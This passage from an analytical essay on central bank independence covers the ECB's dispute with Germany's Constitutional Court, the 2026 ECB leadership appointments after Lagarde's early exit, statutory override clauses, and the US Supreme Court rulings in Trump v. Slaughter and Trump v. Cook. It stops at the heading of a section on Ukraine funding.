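Taken literally, the promise rules out pressing the ECB for an assessment, since that is an attempt to influence it. Advocate General Jacobs's narrower test forbids only undue influence, so it would allow a government to ask for reasons, especially as the treaty already requires the ECB to give them. A government may even sue the ECB in the Court of Justice, which is far more forceful than sending a letter. The request alone was therefore probably lawful, but it is harder to defend when combined with the threat that the Bundesbank would stop carrying out the policy. A minister who wrote "please explain your policy, or our central bank will stop carrying it out" would be applying the kind of pressure that Article 130 exists to prevent. The German government could say that the threat came from a court it did not control, but the effect on the ECB was the same.

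### How the dispute was settled

In a press release on the day of the judgment, the ECB (2020) took note of the ruling, said it remained committed to its mandate, and pointed out that the Court of Justice had already found that it was acting within that mandate. If the ECB answered the German court, it would seem to accept the authority of a national court, and perhaps encourage others to make similar demands, but if it did nothing, the Bundesbank might have to stop taking part in the bond purchases.

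The ECB supplied the reasons without admitting that it had a duty to. At its regular meeting in early June 2020, the Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of its bond purchases at some length, and it published an account later that month. It also let the Bundesbank pass unpublished documents to the German authorities. The ECB therefore dealt with its own member bank and did not reply to the court. According to a Bundestag note, the government and parliament received confidential ECB documents that June.

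On 2 July the Bundestag passed a motion that the governing parties had drafted with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats. It declared that the ECB's account of proportionality was comprehensible and that the court's requirements had been met. The finance ministry agreed. The Bundesbank continued to take part in the bond purchases after the court's three-month deadline passed on 5 August.

Some of the complainants did not accept this. Bündnis Bürgerwille, the campaign group behind one of the complaints, objected in *Alliance Citizens Will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) that most of the documents were secret and that not even the Constitutional Court knew their contents. The group applied for disclosure on the day the deadline expired. The applicants also argued that the ECB had still not met the court's requirements. According to the Federal Constitutional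 Court's order, one application asked the judges to stop the Bundesbank's participation and have it sell its bonds.

On 29 April 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed both applications for an order of execution (*Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021). It found them inadmissible and in any case unfounded (Klamert, *The Weiss/PSPP story*, 2021). Bonini, a lawyer at the University of Milano-Bicocca, explains that they were inadmissible because they went beyond what an order of execution can legitimately cover. Such an order carries out what a judgment has already decided, and the 2020 judgment had not decided whether a later assessment would be good enough. The court held the applications unfounded because the government and the Bundestag had wide discretion in responding, and had not plainly overstepped it by finding the ECB's explanation sufficient.

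The court demanded comprehensible reasons and, when the ECB gave some, left politicians to judge whether they were comprehensible. This ended the conflict and was probably the wisest course. It also meant the public could not check much of the evidence. A complainant who had doubted the ECB's word in 2015 still had to rely on it in 2021, along with the Bundestag's assurance.

The judgment did have some effect on the ECB. *Was bleibt vom Recht auf Demokratie* ("What remains of the right to democracy"), a German essay sympathetic to the complainants, credits it with changing the culture of the Governing Council, after the ECB had long refused to treat side effects as a limit on its mandate. The ECB's revised monetary policy strategy of July 2021 supports this reading, because it expressly includes the proportionality of decisions and their possible side effects in the council's regular analysis.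 Nobody forced the ECB to keep the practice once the German case was over, so whether a national court had instructed the ECB or persuaded it is open to interpretation.

On 9 June 2021, three weeks after the German court published its dismissal, the European Commission responded to the challenge to the Court of Justice by opening an infringement case against Germany for violating the primacy and uniform application of EU law. A judgment in that case would have required the Court of Justice to rule on its own dispute with the German court, which would then have had to decide whether to follow the ruling this time.

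The Commission closed its infringement case against Germany on 2 December 2021, after the German government had formally recognised the primacy of EU law and the binding force of the Court of Justice's decisions. The government also stated that only the Court of Justice can review the legality of EU acts, and it promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding. It is hard to see what the government could do beyond arguing its case before the Constitutional Court. Pressuring the judges would violate their independence, just as pressuring the central bank would violate Article 130.

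The German court still claims the power to review EU acts, but has since used that power cautiously. In December 2022 it rejected complaints about the EU's joint borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund, finding no manifest breach of the EU's powers.

### The pandemic purchase programme

By the time of the 2020 judgment, the ECB was already running another bond programme, the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP). It had announced PEPP on 18 March 2020 with a budget of €750 billion, which it later raised to €1,850 billion. The German judges said that their ruling did not concern measures taken in the coronavirus crisis.

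The PEPP is harder to defend against the charge of monetary financing than the PSPP was. The German judges had cleared the PSPP of that charge chiefly because of the 33% limits and the capital key. The ECB did not apply those limits to the PEPP, and it used the capital key as a guide but let purchases deviate from it temporarily to buy more bonds from the countries under most strain. It also made Greek bonds eligible, although their credit rating was then too low for the PSPP.

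Opponents of the ECB challenged the PEPP in the Constitutional Court in 2021. By the end of 2024, when the ECB stopped replacing the programme's maturing bonds, the challenge had not produced a judgment against the programme. The ECB's best defence is a part of Weiss that the German judges did not reject. In it, the Court of Justice held that the safeguards a programme needs under Article 123 depend on its features and on the economic conditions in which the ECB adopts it. A sudden closure of much of the economy could justify looser limits than a long spell of low inflation would. The same reasoning could apply in a war, but it does not settle how far an emergency can loosen the limits before purchases become monetary financing.

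## Does legal independence give independence in practice?

Legal independence gives the ECB only partial independence in practice. Article 130 TFEU forbids governments to instruct the bank, but governments choose the people who run it, and a government that picks someone who already agrees with it need not give orders. Ministers can also criticise the bank in public, help a departing official find another job, or borrow so much that higher interest rates would endanger the state's finances. Article 130 prevents little of this. Appointments are probably the most important of these means of influence, and much can depend on their timing, as the ECB's president showed in 2026 when she resigned months before an election in her own country.

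### Who chooses the Executive Board

Euro-area governments nominate candidates for the ECB's Executive Board. Their finance ministers, meeting in the Council of the EU, recommend one candidate, whom the national leaders in the European Council appoint after consulting the European Parliament and the ECB's Governing Council. The treaty requires candidates to have recognised standing and professional experience in monetary or banking matters, but it does not exclude politicians. Luis de Guindos moved straight from Spain's economy ministry to the vice-presidency of the ECB in 2018, and Christine Lagarde, president since 2019, is a former French finance minister.

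The ministers' recommendation needs the support of 72% of the euro countries, with at least 65% of the euro area's population, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB succession race begins as euro area nominates two for top role* (2026). At least 16 of the 21 countries must therefore agree, so six countries can block a candidate together, even if they are small. Germany and France can also block a candidate by themselves, because they have about 152 million of the euro area's 359 million people, which leaves the other 19 countries with only 58%. To appoint someone, the two would still need the support of 14 other countries.

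The consultations have little influence. In 2012 the European Parliament voted against Yves Mersch of Luxembourg, mainly because governments had not put forward any women, and the leaders appointed him anyway.

The treaty does not reserve Board seats for any country, but the largest countries expect to have one, and this has caused disputes. In 1998 most governments wanted the Dutchman Wim Duisenberg as the ECB's first president, while France wanted Jean-Claude Trichet. The leaders appointed Duisenberg for the full eight years, but he said he would not serve all of them because of his age. He left in 2003 and Trichet succeeded him. In 2011 France supported Italy's Mario Draghi for president and expected an Italian already on the Board, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, to give up his seat to a French member. Nobody could dismiss Bini Smaghi, whose term ran until 2013. He stayed for months, even after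 Italy's prime minister publicly asked him to go, but left at the end of 2011.

The Bini Smaghi affair is a fair example of what the rules on removal achieve. They let him choose when to leave but did not stop two governments from treating his seat as something to trade.

Each country also chooses its own central bank governor. If all 21 governors had the minimum five-year term and no country reappointed anyone, nearly five of the Governing Council's 27 members, including Board members, would change each year. After three years the newcomers would be a majority. In practice many governors serve longer, so the change would be slower, but governments that agreed could still replace most of the council without amending the treaty. The council is protected against this because 21 governments with different interests make the appointments at different times. An AI overseer with a single head would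 lack that protection, because one appointment could change its direction.

### The bargain of 2026

On 29 October 2026 Lagarde announced that she would leave on 7 February 2027 instead of 31 October. Two other Board members were due to leave. Isabel Schnabel of Germany was resigning on 3 January to join the International Monetary Fund, and the term of Philip Lane, the Irish chief economist, was to end on 31 May. McHugh (2026) reported in *ECB's president Christine Lagarde is resigning nine months early* that observers expected governments to share out the three posts as a package.

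Two candidates for the presidency came forward by the 6 November deadline. Pablo Hernández de Cos had run Spain's central bank and now headed the Bank for International Settlements, a Basel-based organisation of central banks. Klaas Knot had run the Dutch central bank for 14 years. Both were clearly qualified. Analysts saw Knot as a hawk, someone who favours higher interest rates to hold down inflation, and Hernández de Cos as more of a dove.

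The press soon reported the outlines of a deal. According to iefimerida's *Παζάρια Γαλλίας-Γερμανίας για τον διάδοχο της Κριστίν Λαγκάρντ στην ΕΚΤ*, a Greek report that drew on the Financial Times and Handelsblatt, France and Germany would support Hernández de Cos, a German would become chief economist, and France would get Schnabel's seat, which covers the ECB's market operations. The German government at first denied that it had settled anything. But *Wer folgt auf Christine Lagarde?*, by Diesteldorf, Föderl-Schmid and colleagues, also reported that Berlin was backing Hernández de Cos while seeking the chief economist's post for Markus Brunnermeier, a German professor at Princeton.

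On 26 November, four weeks after Lagarde's announcement, the euro countries agreed on this division. The French seat went to Laurence Boone, a former OECD chief economist and former minister under President Emmanuel Macron. A diplomatic source cited in Dnews' *Συμφωνία για τον διάδοχο της Λαγκάρντ στο ΕΚΤ* said that even the Netherlands had supported the Spaniard in the end. The formal consultations began only after governments had settled on one name for each post, and WFTV's *Leaders choose Spain's former central bank head*, an Associated Press report, calls the remaining steps formalities. The appointments were not yet final in early December. Fakti's *Three Key Appointments to Reshape ECB Leadership* dates the candidates' hearing in the Parliament's economic committee to 7 December and the leaders' decision to the end of the month.

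The three posts carry only three of the 21 votes at a monetary policy meeting, but they have more influence than that because the president chairs the meetings and the chief economist proposes the interest rate decision. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, celebrated the result as a sign of his country's leading role in Europe, although Board members are supposed to serve the euro area as a whole.

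Marco Wagner, an analyst at Commerzbank, thought that many of the governments choosing the ECB president would probably prefer a dove, who would favour lower interest rates, because their debts were rising. That is the opposite of what the economist Kenneth Rogoff recommended in an influential 1985 argument for independence, which held that society does best to hand monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. In her lecture *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, Schnabel (2026) cites evidence that US presidents also depart from Rogoff's advice, by picking candidates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose views on monetary policy match their own.

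There are good reasons not to read too much into the choice, however. A reputation is a poor guide to how someone will vote in new circumstances, and circumstances had changed. The war in Iran had pushed up energy prices, and the ECB had raised rates twice that year. Hernández de Cos told the Parliament in writing that the immediate task was to keep the energy shock from turning into lasting inflation. Holger Schmieding, chief economist at Berenberg bank, expected no major change of policy, because the Governing Council usually decides by consensus. Nobody has suggested that the candidates promised anything in return for their posts. But governments would not need a promise if they had already found someone they were comfortable with, and a court could hardly object to their choosing such a person.

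### Should a president leave before an election?

Lagarde had for months avoided committing to complete her term. In July, asked by journalists about rumours of an early exit, she said that "the captain stays on the ship" when there are clouds on the horizon, but she would not promise to stay until the end (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Lagarde Says She Will Stay on ECB Ship Amid Early Exit Talk*, 2026). She had also said that when she agreed with Macron to take the job, she expected to stay five years, not eight.

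In October Lagarde said she was leaving early because she wanted to speak freely on matters outside monetary policy and no longer felt able to be neutral. Il Giornale's *Lagarde lascia la Bce in anticipo* notes that she was partly answering a question about French politics, but spoke of principles at stake in many parts of the world. Lauer (2026), in *Lagarde zum vorzeitigen Abgang*, reported that people close to her linked her departure to France's presidential election in spring 2027, in which the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen was the favourite. Lagarde has not said that she meant to influence the choice of her successor, but her departure allowed Macron, rather than the winner of the election, to take part in it.

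The governor of the Bank of France, François Villeroy de Galhau, had already announced in February 2026 that he would leave early, after 11 years in office. Lagarde (2026), in *Statement from Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank*, called this a "personal decision". His second term would have run until the autumn of 2027. France's president nominates the governor, so his departure also moved an important appointment to before the election, but the timing does not establish why he left.

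Prominent economists in Germany defended Lagarde's decision to leave early. Xinhua's *Lagarde's early exit raises questions over ECB independence, policy outlook* (2026) reports that Marcel Fratzscher, head of the German Institute for Economic Research, praised her sense of responsibility towards Europe and the ECB. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute in Munich, pointed to a significant risk that a radical candidate would win in France. On this view, leaving early protects the bank from a government that might obstruct the appointment of a new president or demand a pliable one.

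Markus Ferber, a German member of the European Parliament, asked whether the ECB, after insisting on its independence for so long, was making itself dependent on election dates in the member states. The president's eight-year term is meant to separate the office from national elections. If presidents leave whenever an unwelcome party seems likely to win in a member state, elections will determine when their terms end.

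The resignation averted a limited but real danger. France has about 19% of the euro area's population, so Le Pen could not have imposed or blocked a candidate without partners. France and Italy together have roughly 35%, which is right at the threshold for blocking one. A hostile French government could therefore have delayed the appointment and demanded major concessions in return for its consent, but it could not have taken control of the ECB. The danger was greater because French debt was under pressure in the bond markets.

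The harm from an early exit is also easy to underestimate. Hernández de Cos will receive a full eight-year term, not the remainder of Lagarde's, so if he completes it, the next vacancy will come in February 2035. The French president elected in 2027 will leave office in 2032 unless re-elected, and may never take part in choosing the head of the ECB. Because the treaty shields the bank from voters once its leaders are appointed, voters influence it mainly through the elected governments that choose those leaders. The defence of an early exit holds only if its supporters would accept the same move in favour of a far-right president who was about to lose office.

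A different rule on terms would reduce the temptation to time resignations. At the Federal Reserve, someone who replaces a governor mid-term serves only the rest of that term, so there is less to gain from a well-timed resignation. Another drawback of the ECB's rule is that all three new terms will end within five months of one another in 2035, so governments will again be able to trade half of the Board as a package.

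### Law and practice in the research

Economists have tried for decades to measure how far practice follows the law. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central bank laws in force in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They rated 16 features of each law from 0 to 1, covering the governor's tenure, who makes policy, the bank's objectives and the limits on lending to the government. The lending limits made up half of their weighted index.

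Researchers also counted how often central bank governors changed, because governments may ignore the law. A turnover rate of 0.2 a year means a new governor every five years on average. Governors who change more often than governments do probably depend on the politicians in power. Legal independence went together with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where governor turnover was a better guide to inflation. Causation may run both ways, since a government can also dismiss a governor because inflation is high.

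Turnover is a crude measure of independence, as the authors knew, because a governor who always obeys the government may stay for decades. By February 2027 the ECB will have changed presidents four times in almost 29 years. That is about 0.14 changes a year, which looks very safe, but the rate does not reflect Duisenberg's understanding with the leaders or the timing of Lagarde's exit.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, compared inflation before and after countries made their central banks more independent. The reforms reduced inflation most in countries whose institutions placed moderate constraints on politicians. Where those constraints were weak, politicians could disregard the new law, and where they were strong, policy had already been fairly sound. The study also found signs of a "seesaw effect", in which governments that lost control of the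 money supply turned to other tools, such as higher public spending.

Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched analysts' country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards for accounts of pressure from politicians. Roughly a tenth of the banks faced such pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection, and nearly all of it was for lower interest rates or other looser policy. Her method misses any pressure the analysts did not hear about, which could include private telephone calls to governors. A report of pressure also does not mean that the bank gave in.

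*Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2016) extends the 1992 index to 182 countries. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) covers 155 countries over a century with a longer list of criteria, including the bank's finances, and finds that legal independence has continued to rise since the 2008 financial crisis. Yet in May 2026, according to Eunews, Lagarde warned that independence in practice had declined over the past decade. Both can be true, because politicians can put pressure on a governor without a vote to change the law.

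### Debt and deregulation

Schnabel's lecture of May 2026 describes two ways in which independence can weaken while the law stays the same. The first is fiscal dominance. When a government has large debts, higher interest rates can threaten its solvency, and the central bank may have to tolerate inflation to prevent insolvency. She cites forecasts that US public debt will rise from 124% of national output in 2025 to 142% in 2031, and simulations in which ageing adds more than 30 percentage points to the euro area's debt ratio by 2050. Many governments have also shortened the maturity of the debt they issue, so a rate rise increases their interest costs sooner. The second is financial dominance, in which banks and investment funds are so fragile that a rate rise could set off a crisis. Looser financial regulation makes this more likely, and bank rescues add to public debt.

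Recent experience is more reassuring than the warning. The ECB raised its deposit rate from minus 0.5% to 4% in little more than a year from 2022, despite high public debts, and kept raising it during the collapse of Credit Suisse. Schnabel attributes this partly to the stricter bank rules adopted after 2008, which is why she opposes dismantling them. She also wants governments to reduce their deficits and central banks to use bond purchases more sparingly as a stimulus. As a central banker she has an interest in making this case, but the mechanism is plausible. Article 130 does not prevent it, because heavy government borrowing can constrain a central bank without anyone giving it instructions.

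### Does the rank of the law matter?

Schnabel describes the ECB's autonomy as "uniquely fortified by an international treaty". Most of the research cannot test whether treaty protection helps. The 1992 index scores what a central bank law provides, not how hard the law is to change, so the same wording gets the same score in a statute as in a treaty.

Gutiérrez (2003) did separate the two levels in *Inflation Performance and Constitutional Central Bank Independence*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean. She found lower inflation in countries whose constitutions protected the central bank's independence. This is some evidence for entrenchment, but the sample is small, and a country that can pass a constitutional amendment may already have turned against inflation. That shift in opinion could explain both the amendment and the lower inflation.

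A similar test for the EU treaties would be difficult because they bind all the member states at once. Britain and Norway, whose central banks rest on ordinary statutes, offer a rough comparison. Both had low inflation in the two decades before the pandemic, much as the euro area did, which fits the finding that legal reforms change little where politicians already face strong constraints. However, average inflation in quiet years doesn't show the main benefit of a treaty, which is to stop a determined government on the rare occasion when it tries to take control of the central bank. President Trump's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor in 2025 was such an occasion, and only a statute protected the governor.

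## How well do ordinary statutes protect independent bodies?

An ordinary statute can protect an independent body for decades, but it has weaknesses that a treaty or constitution mostly lacks. The legislature can repeal it by a normal vote, and some statutes contain a clause that lets ministers take over. In a country with a written constitution, judges may also find that the legislature had no power to grant the protection. The US Supreme Court ruled this way on the Federal Trade Commission on 29 June 2026, and its reasoning applies to most other American regulators. The same day, it let a governor of the Federal Reserve keep her job.

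### Statutes that let ministers take over

The Bank of England has set British interest rates on its own since 1997, and the *Bank of England Act 1998* put the arrangement into law. Section 19 of the act lets the Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor, give the bank directions on monetary policy. The Treasury must be satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It has to issue the directions as an order and lay the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both houses approve it, and after three months in any case. While it is in force, the bank's statutory objective of price stability has no effect. No government has used the power. (Britain could have such a law as an EU member because a protocol exempted it from Article 130.)

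Australia set a lower threshold for overriding its central bank. Section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act*, as parliament wrote it in 1959, lets the government act when it disagrees with the bank's board over whether monetary policy best serves the Australian people. The treasurer and the board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position, and the government can then set the policy through an order of the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice. The government must accept responsibility for the policy, and within 15 sitting days the treasurer must give both houses of parliament the order, the government's reasons and the board's statement. Parliament does not have to approve the order, but voters can read both sides' arguments.

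No treasurer has used this power either. An independent review of the bank recommended repealing it in 2023, but parliament kept an override when it reformed the bank the following year. During the debate on the reform, the Greens demanded that the treasurer use the power to cut interest rates in return for their support, and he refused.

A statute can make a central bank independent and also set out how the government may overrule it. The argument for including this power is that a government with no lawful way to overrule the bank may look for a less visible one, such as opening a criminal inquiry or invoking a security law. An order that names the responsible minister, gives reasons and expires is easier to oppose. It is also fairer to the governor, who can carry out the government's policy without pretending to agree with it, or resign over it.

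Canada adopted an override after a dispute showed the problems with not having one. In the late 1950s, ministers disclaimed responsibility for the tight monetary policy of James Coyne, the central bank's governor. In 1961, after further quarrels, the government introduced a bill declaring his office vacant. The House of Commons passed it, but the Senate, where the opposition had a majority, heard Coyne's defence and declined to pass it. Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the public understanding that the government had the final say but would have to exercise it openly. Since 1967 the law has allowed the finance minister to give the governor a written directive, which must be specific, limited in time and published immediately, but no minister has issued one.

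These clauses may do harm even though governments have not used them. A governor who knows the treasurer can overrule the bank may give way in advance, and outsiders could not tell that concession from an independent decision. The limits on their use would also be fairly weak in a war. The Treasury would easily satisfy itself that economic circumstances were extreme, and a government with a majority in Parliament could probably get its order approved within 28 days. Publicity is also a weaker check when ministers say their real reasons are secret. An override clause is therefore better at showing who overruled an independent body than at preventing the body from being overruled.

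### Why the Federal Trade Commission lost its protection

American law protects independent agencies mainly by allowing their members to be removed only for cause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Under its statute, the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and he relied on Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to the president.

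Slaughter sued and won in the district court. The judge followed *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for the same commission. But in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices ruled against her and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 precedent.

Chief Justice John Roberts began his majority opinion with the Constitution, which puts one person in charge of the executive branch. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that voters can hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can dismiss them at will. Roberts argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789 when it created the first departments. The Supreme Court had confirmed it in 1926, in a case about the postmaster of Portland, Oregon.

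The 1935 judges had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Roberts rejected that description. The commission enforces or administers about 80 statutes. It writes rules with the force of law, decides cases in its own proceedings, and sues companies in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. In the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

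Slaughter had proposed a softer rule that would let Congress place reasonable limits on dismissals. Roberts answered that Congress could then remove the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department from the president's control.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention the president removing executive officers, that early writers disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The ABA Journal reports that she called the majority's theory of executive power "half-baked" and predicted chaos.

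Congress gave these agencies wide powers on the understanding that the president would not control them. The Court removed their independence but left the powers in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), both the dissent and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have granted such powers without the protection from removal. Gorsuch added that a president would probably veto any attempt to take them back. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to withdraw powers it had granted by ordinary statute.

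### How Lisa Cook stayed in office

The Federal Reserve's independence also rests on a statute. Its Board of Governors has seven members with 14-year terms, whom the president may remove only "for cause". No president had tried to remove one before August 2025, when Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor since 2022. The director of the federal housing agency had accused her of mortgage fraud, saying that in 2021 she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Trump called on her to resign less than 30 minutes after the director posted the accusation online, and sent her a letter of dismissal five days later. Cook denies the allegations, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

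A district court ordered on 9 September that Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and the Court refused by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts again wrote the majority opinion, and rejected three arguments by the government: that no court could review the president's finding of cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would count as cause, and that judges could not keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. He wrote that accepting any of them would turn the statutory protection into employment at will.

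The majority decided the case on the narrower ground of procedure. Shortly before Congress wrote the Federal Reserve Act in 1913, the Court had stated that an official with a fixed term was entitled to notice and a hearing before removal. Cook was therefore entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A written exchange might be enough. The government suggested that the president's post had given her notice, but the post contained only the words "Cook must resign, now!!!" and a link to a news article.

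The interim order is the most impressive part of the result. A judge protected Cook's position within 15 days of the president's letter, although she had only a statute to rely on. Latvia's governor was protected by a treaty, yet he spent a year out of office before the EU's Court of Justice restored him. The difference is mainly due to the courts' powers and speed. Roberts wrote that without such orders a president could keep a governor out for very long periods while the case dragged on. The judges in the Latvian case reasoned in much the same way.

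The Supreme Court had treated other American officials differently, suspending lower-court orders that would have let Slaughter and members of two other boards keep working during their lawsuits. In theory, all of them could get interim protection, but it depended on whether the justices thought the underlying statute was valid.

### What counts as cause?

The Court left the meaning of "cause" largely open. The government argued that it covers any concern about a person's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence", but not policy disagreements. Cook argued that it covers only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post, which would exclude private conduct before her appointment. Roberts rejected both definitions and said only that the Federal Reserve's role called for a "substantial threshold".

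Whether a charge meets that threshold depends at least partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Judges should ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit for the post or the president simply wants someone more agreeable. Without such a test, Roberts reasoned, a president could use any mistake as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates.

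A deliberate lie to a mortgage lender might well meet the test, since the Federal Reserve supervises banks, but a careless answer on a form probably would not. The justices could not tell which they were dealing with because the record did not contain the mortgage documents.

The ruling therefore did not end Cook's case, which went back to the lower courts to establish the facts. A week later, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) predicted that those courts would say more about the meaning of "cause" and the procedure she was owed. Trump can also give Cook proper notice, consider her answer and dismiss her again, in which case she can ask the courts to review his reasons.

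### Why the Federal Reserve is an exception

The majority decided whether the Federal Reserve's protection was constitutional, although the government had not questioned it and the parties had not argued the point. It did so in reply to a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas, because the Slaughter ruling would otherwise have left the central bank's status in doubt.

The majority relied on history. In 1791 the first Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, whose directors answered to private shareholders. The Second Bank followed in 1816, and the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Both banks influenced monetary conditions outside the president's control. Roberts inferred that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy free from political interference, and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition in a larger economy.

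Thomas replied that the early banks had no governmental power. They did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, whereas the Federal Reserve Board can ban individuals from banking and penalize them. He argued that this is plainly executive power under the test in the Slaughter ruling. He also noted that the people who designed the Federal Reserve admired Germany's central bank and ridiculed the American tradition. He concluded that the Federal Reserve's governors must be removable at will and that no court had the authority to keep Cook in office.

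The other three dissenters did not go that far. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, complained that the Court had spent more than 280 days on an urgent application and then settled difficult questions that the lower courts had barely addressed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also thought the district court's order barred the president from dismissing Cook over the mortgage allegations no matter how much process he gave her. The majority read the order as blocking only the dismissal by the August letter.

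Thomas and Barrett seem to have the stronger historical argument. The early banks do resemble the Federal Reserve in monetary policy, but that resemblance does not explain the Board's regulatory powers, and the majority's constitutional discussion is short. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave the practical reason more openly, writing that even temporary doubt about the central bank's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. Only he and Roberts agreed with the outcome of both cases, so the present law depends on two justices who accepted both the rule and the exception.

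The Federal Reserve's position is stronger than the five-to-four vote makes it look. Kavanaugh pointed out that only Thomas would have held its independence unconstitutional. The other dissenters objected mostly to the timing and handling of the case.

### Which bodies can Congress still protect?

In the United States, a statute alone can no longer protect the heads of most executive regulators from dismissal. The Slaughter judgment strictly covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar powers and similar clauses limiting dismissal, so the president can probably now dismiss their members at will. A new regulator of AI companies would be in the same position if it had the usual powers. Restoring the protection would take either a reversal by the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment, which normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of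 the 50 states.

| Kind of body | Protection against dismissal after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commissions that write binding rules, decide cases against companies or sue them | None for the FTC, and probably none for the others |
| Federal Reserve Board | Removal only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond |
| Bodies that only investigate and inform Congress | Probably still possible |
| Specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court | Undecided |
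| Officials below the head of an agency, administrative judges and civil servants | Not directly addressed, and now uncertain |
| State agencies | Unaffected, because Article II concerns only the federal government |

Roberts left room for bodies that only investigate and inform because the Court, in a 1976 case, had treated such work as an aid to Congress in making laws, distinct from the executive's power to sue. Congress could therefore still protect an inspector who publishes findings more safely than a regulator who can stop a product. But a body that cannot act on its findings depends on somebody else to do so, and in the federal government that is usually an official whom the president can dismiss.

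Congress also cannot easily put new regulators under the Federal Reserve's exception. The majority said in a footnote that it was upholding the Fed's existing structure and powers, and was not suggesting that Congress could add regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. German judges similarly refused in 1993 to extend the ECB's exemption from democratic control to other fields.

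Congress can still restrain a president indirectly. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also require a quorum before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority of the agency's members for important decisions. Such rules would make it harder for a president to use an agency aggressively, but they could not make the agency act against the president's wishes, and they might leave it unable to act at all.

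### Why has the Federal Reserve's protection held?

The Federal Reserve is the best evidence that a statute can protect an independent body, and few treaties have a better record of doing so. It has existed since 1913, and no president tried to dismiss a governor in its first 111 years. The first attempt had not succeeded by the summer of 2026.

Financial markets are part of the explanation. In April 2025 Trump attacked the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, and share prices and the dollar fell. The next day he said he had no intention of firing him. Markets may also have influenced how the justices published their rulings. The Washington Examiner's *Roberts threads the needle on executive power* argues that the Court posted both decisions at the same moment so that investors would not spend half an hour believing that the president controlled the central bank. This is a plausible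 inference. Few regulators can count on such support, since dismissing an FTC commissioner, for example, does not immediately make mortgages more expensive.

The long tradition on which the Court relied is less comforting on a closer look. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension of the Second Bank's charter in 1832. The country then had no central bank for about 80 years. Both banks had been independent, and ordinary politics ended them all the same. Roberts himself wrote that any change to the Federal Reserve's protection must come from Congress, which could repeal the words "for cause" by a simple majority in each house if the president signed the bill. (In the Senate, the filibuster would in practice usually raise the requirement to 60 of the 100 votes.)

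The protection also covers only dismissal. In April 1942, a few months after the United States entered the Second World War, the Federal Reserve agreed with the Treasury to hold down the interest rate on short-term government debt at 0.375%. It also kept long-term rates at or below 2.5%, buying bonds when necessary. The governors kept their for-cause protection throughout, and nobody had to threaten it. When they wanted to raise rates during the Korean War, President Harry Truman called the whole interest-rate committee to the White House in January 1951 and pressed it to support the government's bonds. The Federal Reserve, though legally independent, helped finance the government on the government's terms for almost nine years, until it regained control of its policy that March in an agreement with the Treasury.

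## Did the ECB's treaty protection hold under pressure to fund Ukraine?

The ECB's treaty protection held in late 2025, though nobody pushed very hard. The European Commission asked the bank to backstop a large loan to Ukraine, and the bank refused, saying that Article 123 TFEU, which bans monetary financing, did not allow it. The governments later borrowed money for Ukraine from investors. But ten days after the refusal became public, they bypassed a different treaty safeguard, the rule that every member state must agree to EU sanctions. Both rules are in the treaties, so treaty status alone cannot explain why the governments respected one and bypassed the other.

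### The plan and the refusal

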